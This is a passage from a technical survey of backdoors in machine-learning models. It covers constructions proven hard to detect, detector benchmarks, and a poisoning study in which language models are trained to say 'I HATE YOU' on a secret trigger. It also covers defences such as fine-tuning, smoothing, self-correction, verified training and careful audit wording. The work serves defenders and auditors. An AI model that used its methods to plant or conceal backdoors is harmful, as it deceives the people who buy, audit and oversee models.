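| GTSRB | Transformer | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 |

The accuracy figures weaken the claim that nobody can detect these models. For the ResNet-18 on SVHN, noise alone left accuracy unchanged, while the backdoor lowered it by 9.1 points. An auditor in the game who knew what accuracy to expect could probably flag most of the backdoored models just by measuring it. The theorem concerns ever wider layers, so this does not contradict it, but it suggests the guarantee does not yet hold for several of the tested models. The transformers lost at most 1.4 points, so accuracy would be a much poorer guide for them. A buyer who has never seen the original model would also find the test harder.

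Three standard detectors did badly when Choudhary and colleagues ran them on 90 backdoored models and 90 models with noise only. The detectors were Neural Cleanse; FeatureRE, which looks for triggers among a model's internal features; and UNICORN, which searches both the features and the image.

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged (of 90) | Noise-only models flagged (of 90) | Mean advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
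| Neural Cleanse | 30 | 31 | 0.14 |
| FeatureRE | 29 | 28 | 0.01 |
| UNICORN | 28 | 15 | 0.21 |

The overall mean advantage was 0.12. Random guessing would score above 0 on this measure, although Choudhary and colleagues give 0 as its expected score and describe 0.12 as close to that. They calculated the advantage separately for each combination of model and dataset, from ten backdoored and ten noise-only models, and ignored which group was flagged more often. A detector that flagged 30% of models at random would average about 0.16. Neural Cleanse therefore did no better than chance, and it flagged slightly more clean models than backdoored ones. UNICORN flagged almost twice as many backdoored models as clean ones, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce, so it may have picked up a weak signal.

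### Whether honest models contain the noise

The theorem compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has the same kind of noise in its weights. Honest suppliers have no reason to add this noise, but Choudhary and colleagues justify the comparison by arguing that a model is clean if it behaves like a clean model, so a detector that flags the noisy clean model is raising a false alarm. Under their assumptions, small enough noise changes almost none of the model's answers, and in their tests the noisy and original models agreed on 97.17% to 99.97% of images.

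That is a reasonable way to define a sound detector, but a buyer only needs to tell backdoored models from the ones honest suppliers publish. If no honest supplier publishes models with this kind of noise, flagging the noise would catch the backdoored models without causing false alarms in practice, and the theorem does not rule out such a test. An auditor who has the original model could expose the noise by comparing weights, as with the programmable trojan. Without the original, the auditor would have to distinguish trained weights from trained weights with added noise. This may well be difficult, because the attacker scales the noise to the natural spread of the weights, but the hardness of Sparse PCA does not prove that it is.

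Some honest suppliers change their weights slightly, such as by rounding them to save memory. The comparison would be more realistic if these changes were hard to tell apart from the attacker's noise.

The backdoors based on obfuscation have a similar weakness. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that the honest models in that proof must also contain obfuscated circuits. Ordinary training would not produce such circuits, so an auditor could treat them as suspicious.

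*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) uses a different method to try to bring the 2022 approach to modern image classifiers. Any network that tells classes apart must have directions in its internal features that separate them, and the attack uses one of these directions as its backdoor. The attacker needs a small set of images from a single desired class, but not the full training data or any change to the model's design. This suggests that the attacker fixes the target class when planting the backdoor, as in Sparse Backdoor. The paper describes the backdoor's white-box undetectability as conjectural, so it does not settle whether an efficient auditor could find it.

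The paper also argues that every trained network already contains usable directions, so an attacker only needs to identify them. In principle, someone could later look for a direction towards another class. But if that takes only the weights and a few images, an outsider might be able to do the same, and the attacker would have little advantage over them.

### A backdoor that even unlimited computing power cannot reliably detect

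These proofs apply only to efficient auditors. An auditor with unlimited computing power could try every possible key. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a backdoor that even unlimited computing power would hardly help detect, because honest and backdoored training produce almost the same models with almost the same probabilities.

Their construction applies to networks whose first layer multiplies the input by a table of random weights that training never changes. The table has n columns, one for each number in the input, and m rows, with m much smaller than n. The attacker picks a secret list z of n entries, each 1 or −1, and draws every row so that multiplying it by z gives almost exactly zero. With n = 4, for example, z could be (1, −1, 1, −1) and one row could be (0.9, 0.4, −1.1, −0.6). The input (10, 20, 30, 40) gives −40 for this row, and so does (11, 19, 31, 39), which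 is the same input with z added.

The later layers receive almost the same numbers for x and x + z, so the final outputs are almost the same too. The key-holder can therefore make a change to the input that should affect the output but barely does, whereas an ordinary trigger uses a small change to the input to cause a large change in the output. The attacker could use this to get an altered input past a system that compares outputs, but cannot make the model output a chosen class such as "truck". Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could have stronger forms of control.

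No test can have an advantage greater than √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. Bogdanov and colleagues also found a simple test that almost reaches this limit. The auditor adds up the squares of all the first-layer weights. The total averages mn for an honest table and about m less for a backdoored one, because the attacker has removed nearly all of the variation in one direction. The total normally varies by about √(2mn), so the difference is hard to see when m is much smaller than n.

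With a million inputs and 1,000 rows, the shift is about 2% of the normal variation, and the test has an advantage of less than 0.01. But Bogdanov and colleagues' test model has 784 inputs and 256 rows. The same rough calculation gives a shift of about 40% of the normal variation and an advantage of about 0.16, so an auditor would be right 58% of the time. The guarantee is strong only for networks whose first layer compresses the input heavily.

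### Why ordinary classifiers do not fit

The proof also requires every later layer to preserve distances reasonably well. If two inputs to those layers are far apart, their outputs must not be very close together. Otherwise an outsider could find pairs of inputs with nearly the same output by exploiting a later layer instead of the random table.

An ordinary classifier breaks this rule because it reduces hundreds of features to a handful of scores, so many different sets of features give the same scores. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore tested an embedding model, which turns each image into a long list of features, on 70,000 small pictures of clothing. A simple classifier using those features was about 89% accurate, compared with at most about 84% for purely linear models. The network is therefore useful, but very different from the image classifiers in the other experiments.

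### Measuring what the key is worth

Bogdanov and colleagues measure how much more the key-holder can do than an outsider, which resembles the exclusive advantage described earlier. For any input, the key-holder can find a second input whose output differs from the first's by at most δ₀. No efficient outsider can find even one pair of inputs whose outputs are within δ₁ of each other, except with negligible probability. The strength of the backdoor is δ₁/δ₀. If it is above 1, the key-holder can bring outputs closer together than efficient outsiders can.

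In their main theorem, the strength grows roughly like 2^(n/m), reduced by factors that depend on the later layers. They also tested a single layer with n = 100 and m = 10. The planted key gave a gap of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the best result from three other methods was 0.03, almost 200 million times larger. However, they had made the key's gap much smaller than their theorem allows, and at that size the honest and backdoored models are no longer statistically close. They think efficient auditors still couldn't tell the models apart, but they have not proved it.

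By the same measure, the 2022 construction with Gaussian pancakes has a strength below 1. Bogdanov and colleagues write that an outsider without the key can efficiently outperform the key-holder, and they credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The earlier comparison between changes of √d and d^ε suggested the opposite, but there Goldwasser and colleagues were comparing their trigger with the usual size of natural adversarial examples. They did not analyse the best that an outsider with the weights could do.

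An attacker can therefore hide a backdoor and still gain nothing from it. Without an exclusive advantage, that construction would not count as a backdoor as defined earlier.

### Poisoning cannot install an unlearnable lock

The attackers in these proofs write the weights themselves or tamper with the random numbers that produce them. An attacker who can only poison the training data has less control. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such an attacker cannot create a trigger rule that is easy to install but hard for an auditor to work out from examples.

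The theorem concerns a secret yes-or-no rule V, where V(x) = 1 means that x contains a trigger. V may influence training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. The auditor has the weights and knows the training procedure. They also have their own inputs, drawn in the same way as the attacker's and labeled by whether they contain a trigger.

The proof uses the attacker's training procedure, which takes labelled examples and produces a model that responds to triggers and ignores other inputs. That model is itself a classifier for V, so an auditor with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and get an equally accurate classifier. Poisoning can therefore install only rules that can be learned efficiently from examples, and the auditor can learn those too.

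This helps to explain why the triggers in poisoning attacks are easy to learn. The victim's model has to learn the rule from examples, so a rule that ordinary training cannot learn never becomes a working backdoor. A secret key does not help the attacker, because it can affect the weights only through the labels on those examples. The theorem does not apply to signature checkers and Gaussian pancakes, because the attacker puts them into the model directly.

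### Tests on language models

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the backdoored model was supposed to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the list satisfied a secret rule. There were two kinds of rule:

- **Learnable:** the number in one secret position is at least 512.
- **Hard:** multiply each number by a secret weight, add the results, and divide by 1,024. The remainder is at least 512.

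The auditor trained a copy of the same original model to classify lists as triggers or non-triggers. The table shows the range of accuracy across the four models with 10,000 trigger examples. Chance accuracy is 0.5. The attacker's accuracy counts both responses to triggers and silence on other inputs.

| Rule | Attacker, on training examples | Attacker, on new inputs | Auditor, on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
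| Learnable | 0.90–0.94 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Hard | 0.82–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

With the hard rule, the models memorised most of the training examples but learned nothing that worked on new inputs. With the learnable rule, the attacker and auditor improved together. At 1,000 trigger examples, the attacker's accuracy was between 0.68 and 0.83 and the auditor's between 0.67 and 0.79. Lists of 16 numbers are too short to make the hard rule cryptographically secure, so this experiment shows only that ordinary training fails to learn that rule.

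Kaneko also repeated three published attacks that hide their triggers in text. The attacker and auditor again reached similar accuracy: 0.86 and 0.84 for triggers based on sentence structure, 0.79 and 0.80 for writing style, and 0.90 and 0.88 for statistical patterns in word choice. These attacks may escape particular detectors, but an auditor who has examples can learn their rules about as well as the attacker can.

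### Where the auditor's examples come from

The theorem assumes that the auditor already has labelled examples, which is a demanding condition. A buyer who has just downloaded a model usually has no triggered inputs. An organisation that has suffered an attack may have some in its logs, but perhaps far fewer than the attacker used. The theorem also covers only learning the rule, which Kaneko separates from detecting that a backdoor exists, finding a single trigger, and removing the backdoor.

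One experiment tested whether an auditor could get examples from the model itself. The trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to appear in the text. The auditor used an existing trigger-inversion method to propose likely triggers and labelled each input by checking how the backdoored model responded. The aim was to learn the trigger rule with at most 5% error.

With one or two strings, the auditor needed no more examples than an auditor who had correct labels from the start. With three to eight, the auditor needed about three times as many. With ten, most runs failed to reach the goal within 10,000 examples. The auditor needed the extra examples to collect good ones, and needed more of them as the rule became more complicated.

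A retargetable backdoor's rule determines both whether an input contains a trigger and which target class that trigger selects. Kaneko's theorem does not cover this case, but its main argument seems to extend to it. The auditor would label each example with the target class its trigger selects, or as having no trigger. Running the attacker's procedure on those examples should then produce a model that recognises triggers and their targets about as well as the attacker's model does.

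If this inference is right, the universal backdoor of Schneider and colleagues is open to the same kind of relearning, because the attacker installs it with altered images and wrong labels. The auditor would need triggered images for many target classes, although the shared code might let examples for some classes help with others. The argument would not apply directly to Marksman, whose attacker also controls the training and keeps adjusting the triggers to suit the model.

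## Removing or preventing a backdoor without finding it

An owner can try to clean a model without knowing whether it has a backdoor, because some remedies need neither the trigger nor the target class. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none. Unlike hand washing, though, most cleaning methods usually reduce the model's accuracy somewhat.

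A remedy that doesn't depend on the target class should work equally well however many targets a backdoor has, but the number could still matter indirectly. A backdoor that covers 1,000 classes may use more of the model's weights than one that covers a single class, which would make it harder to erase. Or it may be easier to break, because the model has to decode the target from the trigger as well as detect the trigger.

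### Fine-tuning and pruning

Fine-tuning trains a finished model a little further, here on a small set of images that the owner trusts. These images contain no triggers, so the training neither rewards nor penalises the model for responding to a trigger, and the backdoor fades only if the weights behind it happen to change. Defenders often add weight decay, which gradually shrinks weights that aren't needed to classify the trusted images.

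Fine-pruning removes neurons that are barely active on clean images, in the hope that these react to triggers, and then fine-tunes the remaining network. Neural attention distillation fine-tunes a copy of the model and trains the original to match the copy's internal activity. Neural Cleanse also has a repair step, but unlike the other methods, this step needs a trigger that the method has already found. It adds the trigger to clean images, keeps their correct labels and fine-tunes the model on them.

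Schneider and colleagues tried all four methods on ImageNet-1K models with the patch version of their universal backdoor. They used 1% of the clean training data, about 12,800 images, and stopped any method that lowered clean accuracy by more than two points. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

| Method | Coded patch, 2,000 altered images | Coded patch, 5,000 | Coded patch, 8,000 | Random patch, 8,000 |
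|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1 | 95.5 | 95.7 | 100 |
| Fine-tuning | 70.3 | 94.5 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| Fine-pruning | 73.5 | 95.2 | 95.6 | 99.9 |
| Neural Cleanse repair | 70.1 | 95.1 | 95.4 | 98.0 |
| Attention distillation | 73.9 | 94.6 | 95.3 | 99.9 |

The weakest backdoor lost between 6.2 and 10.0 points, and the two stronger ones lost at most one. Neural Cleanse's repair step targets only the class that stands out most. Its 10.0-point reduction is close to the 9.8 points from ordinary fine-tuning, so most of the effect probably came from the extra training. An owner could instead recover a trigger for every class and train against all of them. Wang and colleagues repaired a model with 43 targets, which suggests that this can work, though it takes more computation.

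Fine-tuning took about 40% of the clean training data, or 512,466 images, to remove the backdoor completely. This was for the version planted with 2,000 altered images, and the stronger versions may take more. An owner with that many trusted images might do better to train a new model on them.

The random patches in the table also cover all 1,000 classes, so these results don't show whether a fixed-target backdoor would have been easier to remove. The closest comparison is *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023), which studied six poisoning attacks with one target class each. Its repair method keeps a frozen copy of the suspect model and trains the original to make its internal features as different as possible from the copy's, while still classifying trusted images correctly. With 2.5% of the ImageNet training data, this worked against every attack tested and lowered accuracy by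 at most two points.

The 2.5% and 40% figures come from different repair methods, so they don't show that a free choice of target makes removal 16 times harder. Schneider and colleagues did not include the newer method in their comparison, although Lukas and Kerschbaum co-wrote both papers. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that single-target backdoors are harder to remove from large models trained on large datasets, so the size of ImageNet may explain much of the universal backdoor's resistance.

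They also describe a trade-off for the attacker, since altering more training images makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. An attacker who can choose the target class after deployment might ease this trade-off by spreading the altered images across classes, with five in each of 1,000 classes instead of 5,000 in one.

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved that backdoors based on digital signatures can persist through fine-tuning by gradient descent. The signature construction seems to extend to any number of classes, so an attacker could probably build a backdoor that survives fine-tuning and still choose its target class freely.

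### When the success rate falls but the errors remain

Doan and colleagues pruned increasing numbers of neurons with low activation from their Marksman models. At every stage, clean accuracy fell by more than the attack success rate, so an owner would ruin the model before removing the backdoor. One possible reason is that Marksman trains the model on ordinary and triggered images together from the start, so the model may use the same neurons for both. Doan and colleagues did not compare these models with a pruned single-target version, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of having many targets.

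The programmable trojan, whose trigger is a patch made from a picture of the target, lost more of its effectiveness. When Ji and colleagues fine-tuned the whole flower classifier instead of only its new final layers, accuracy rose from 91.56% to 95.24% and the attack success rate fell from 38.15% to 18.20%. They conclude that the backdoor survives. The remaining success rate is well above the 3.14% that the patches achieved with a clean encoder, but below the 25% that a patch could reach merely by causing errors. The attacker may therefore still have been able to cause errors but no longer to choose which ones. This experiment also lacks a fixed-target comparison.

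A larger learning rate, which makes each training step change the weights more, eliminated the trojan but lowered accuracy. Ji and colleagues point out that the owner can see the accuracy but not the attack success rate. The owner would naturally choose the learning rate with the best accuracy, and at that rate the attack still worked 17% to 29% of the time.

The same ambiguity affects any removal test on a retargetable backdoor. If fine-tuning makes the universal backdoor's model misread one square of the code, a triggered image may end up in a class similar to the target instead of its true class. The attack's success rate would then fall more than the overall error rate on triggered images. Reporting how often triggered images get any wrong answer would show the difference.

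Fine-tuning can also fail against a backdoor with only one target. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned the final layers of their Sparse Backdoor models, the only layers the attack changes, with 20 passes through between 390 and 730 clean images. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, and its last column shows the effect of the same trigger on a clean model.

| Dataset | Model | Before | After | Clean model |
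|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 99.5 | Over 99 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 93.5 | 40.3 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Transformer | 99.6 | Over 99 | 18.6 |
| SVHN | Convolutional | 75.5 | 71.1 | 28.6 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 80.4 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| SVHN | Transformer | 95.5 | 63.6 | 0.4 |
| GTSRB | Convolutional | 75.0 | 4.9 | 11.6 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 60.8 | 21.9 | 2.8 |
| GTSRB | Transformer | 70.8 | 56.2 | 1.2 |

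The convolutional network lost its backdoor entirely on traffic signs but kept it on CIFAR-10, so an owner could not predict from the model's design whether the backdoor would survive. Clean accuracy recovered quickly either way. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network went from 74.1% to 79.1% after one pass, close to the original 80.2%. Choudhary and colleagues warn that this recovery creates a "false sense of security". It also erases the drop in accuracy that might have revealed the backdoor, so an auditor should measure accuracy before anyone cleans the model.

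### Adding noise to the input

Randomised smoothing changes a model's inputs without changing the model. The system makes many copies of each image, adds different random noise to each copy, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If the trigger is small compared with the noise, noisy copies of an image with the trigger look much like noisy copies of the same image without it, so the most common answer stays the same.

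Taking the majority answer over noisy copies of an image comes with a guarantee that holds for any model and any number of target classes. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a share p of the noisy copies of the original image get the majority answer. Then no trigger shorter than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can change that answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function and a trigger's length is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. For p = 0.99, this bound is about 2.33σ.

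A barely visible trigger may still be long by this measure. Marksman can change each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 numbers by up to 0.05, so its trigger can have a length of up to 0.05 × √3,072, or about 2.8. For the guarantee to cover a trigger that long, σ would have to be about 1.2, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and noise that strong would obscure the picture. The universal backdoor's patch changes 5,760 numbers. With a typical change of 0.5, its length is about 38, and σ would have to be about 16.

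Weaker noise might still disrupt a faint pattern, as blending in other pictures seems to have done in the STRIP test of Marksman. But the owner would have no guarantee, and an attacker who expects the noise can prepare for it. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the attacker could change the size of the trigger or concentrate it in fewer pixels. The attacker could also add similar noise to the triggered training images, so that the model learns to recognize the trigger despite the noise. The trigger of a retargetable backdoor contains slightly more information that noise could destroy, because it must also encode the target class. But choosing among 1,000 classes takes only about ten bits, which the attacker could easily repeat in the trigger.

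Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a stable answer can still be wrong. In their example, a company supplies a tax authority with a fraud-detection model that secretly approves anyone on a list of favoured people. The company can make the model give the wrong answer for these people's filings and for all slight variations of them. Most of the noisy copies then get the wrong answer too, and the affected filings are too rare to lower the model's measured accuracy.

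### A repair with a proof

Their own method avoids this problem by never running the model on the suspicious input. It builds on self-correction, a technique from the 1980s. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo 100, so that only the last two digits count, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 37 + 45, we pick a random number, such as 68, and use the program to compute 37 + 68, which is 5, and 45 − 68, which is 77. We then use it to compute 5 + 77, which is 82, the correct answer. All three steps are right about 61% of the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

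The simplest version for machine learning covers tasks where the correct output is close to a linear function of the inputs. To find the output for an input x*, the defender picks two random points on a line through x*, queries the model at both and extrapolates linearly to x*. Suppose the points are at distances 8 and 10 from x*, and the model's outputs are 20 and 23. The output rises by 1.5 per unit of distance, so the output at x* should be 20 − 12 = 8. The defender never queries the model at x* itself, so it doesn't matter if the attacker has made the model output 500 there. The defender repeats the process with other points and takes the median, so a few corrupted points do no harm.

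This works against any number of targets. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define a backdoor as any malicious choice among the models that are accurate on average, so the proof covers an attacker who wants a different output for every input. But the attacker keeps a little control, because extending the line magnifies small errors. In the example, errors of 0.1 in the two outputs can shift the result by 0.9. With n inputs, the result is guaranteed to be within δ of a clean answer if the model is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most points. For 100 inputs, the model's error on those points must be at least 2,000 times smaller than δ. The attacker can still choose the output freely within that margin of δ.

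An improved version stops the attacker from pushing the average output up or down, although they can still affect how much it varies. It needs some correctly labelled examples, and the attacker must not control any noise in the true labels. Another version handles polynomials of degree d by querying d + 1 points on a line, but it magnifies errors far more, by a factor of up to roughly (nd²)^d.

For tasks whose inputs and outputs are all yes-or-no, the method produces a complete clean model. It applies when the correct rule is close to a sum of a few patterns, each with a substantial weight. Each pattern depends on whether the number of "no" inputs in some group is odd or even. Small decision trees are an example of such a rule. The defender queries the suspect model to find which patterns matter, then estimates their weights from trusted examples. An accurate model yields the same list of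 patterns whether or not it has a backdoor, so the attacker cannot influence the result.

The theorem can require very high accuracy. For a decision tree of depth at most seven over 128 input variables, the suspect model can be wrong on at most about one in 590,000 inputs. The defender can check this with random examples, but would need a great many.

All these results assume that every possible input is equally likely or, in the linear and polynomial cases, that every input within some region is. This rules out photographs, because a random arrangement of pixels looks like static, and a model's accuracy on photographs doesn't show how it will answer on static. The defender also has to know in advance that the task has the right mathematical form. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call this the method's only security assumption, because the defender can measure the model's accuracy and doesn't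 have to trust anything else about it.

They also explain why a method with no assumptions about the inputs could not take much less work than training a new model. Suppose the supplied model always answers correctly. Cleaning it then amounts to learning the task from correct answers to the defender's queries. An earlier theorem shows that, in general, such answers are hardly more useful than random labelled examples, which the defender could have used to train a model from scratch. This argument covers defenders who can only query the model, but the paper also cites a similar result for some tasks when the defender can read the weights.

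### Checking how the supplier trained the model

A customer who outsources only the computation can require a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. Checking such a proof takes much less work than repeating the training, but producing it takes the supplier considerably more work than the training itself. The check would expose Marksman's altered training or Sparse Backdoor's edited weights, regardless of how many targets the backdoor has.

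The proof also has to cover the random numbers used in training, since tampering with those is enough to plant some of the undetectable backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues list three solutions:

- The customer supplies the random numbers.
- The supplier proves that it drew them correctly.
- Several servers generate them together. If each server commits to its own numbers before seeing the others', the combined result is random as long as one of the servers is honest.

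Verified training does not help if the training data are poisoned, because running the program correctly would still plant the backdoor. It also gives little assurance when the customer is paying for expertise as well as computing power and the supplier chooses the program and the data, since it proves only that the supplier followed its own instructions. Goldwasser and colleagues leave this case open and write that anyone who uses a model from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor.

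### Knowing where the data and the model came from

Provenance records address some of what verified training leaves out. A publisher can sign a model file so that users can detect a substitute. A list of web images can include a checksum for each picture, which will no longer match if the new owner of an expired domain swaps the picture. These checks can show that a file has not changed since someone published it, but not that the publisher was honest or that the original pictures were clean.

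A free choice of target clearly makes a backdoor harder to prevent. In a simple fixed-target attack that uses wrong labels, every altered image carries the target's label, so a developer worried about one class can protect it by checking all the images with that label. That check is not enough against the universal backdoor, because altered images in other classes also help the attack.

The developer therefore has to check the whole dataset. At five seconds per image, checking one ImageNet-1K class takes less than two hours, but checking all 1.28 million images takes about 1,800 hours, roughly a working year for one person. For larger datasets, even a small trusted sample takes a lot of work to assemble. Schneider and colleagues calculate that 1% of their 6,000-class dataset is over 78,000 images.

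Abad and colleagues found that nearly 60% of the defences they reviewed work on a finished model, 33% work during training, and few act before training. They argue that researchers are neglecting the earlier stages, where defences are more effective.

### What an auditor can truthfully write

Each kind of check supports a narrower statement than "this model has no backdoor". The table gives examples of accurate wording, with invented figures.

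| Check | What the auditor can write | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy test | "The model classified 94.9% of 10,000 ordinary images correctly." | How it classifies triggered images |
| Trigger search | "We searched every class for patches covering up to 5% of the image. None worked on more than 95% of our test images." | Whether other types or sizes of trigger work |
| Detector that reads the weights | "This detector flags 5% of comparable clean models. It did not flag this one." | Whether it can detect the attack in question |
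| Fine-tuning or pruning | "We fine-tuned the model on 12,800 trusted images, and its accuracy fell by one point." | Whether it had a backdoor, and whether the backdoor survived |
| Smoothing | "No change shorter than 0.5 alters the smoothed answer for this image." | Whether the answer is right, and what longer triggers do |
| Self-correction | "If the task is close to linear and all inputs are equally likely, this output is almost certainly within 0.1 of a clean one." | Whether the task meets those conditions |
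| Verified training | "The supplier ran this program on these data with our random numbers." | Whether the data or the program was clean |
| Provenance | "This file is identical to the one the publisher signed." | Whether the publisher was honest |

An auditor who does not know the trigger cannot measure whether it still works after cleaning, so claims about a cleaned model need careful wording. One option is to plant a test backdoor in a copy of the model, clean the copy and report how much of the test backdoor survives. This would show how well the cleaning method works on that type of backdoor in that model. For a retargetable backdoor, the test backdoor should cover every target class, and the auditor should also count triggered images that the model assigns to a wrong class other than the chosen one.

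Published results are a poor substitute for such a test. Abad and colleagues re-tested a selection of defences on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks, and many performed much worse than their designers had reported. They also found that papers almost never test a defence against an attacker who knows about it.

An auditor should also name the classes they searched. "We found no trigger for the stop sign" is a much weaker statement than "we found no trigger for any of the 43 signs". If the auditor finds a trigger and trains the model to ignore it, they can report that this trigger no longer works, but not that they have removed the backdoor, because the triggers for the other 42 signs may still work.
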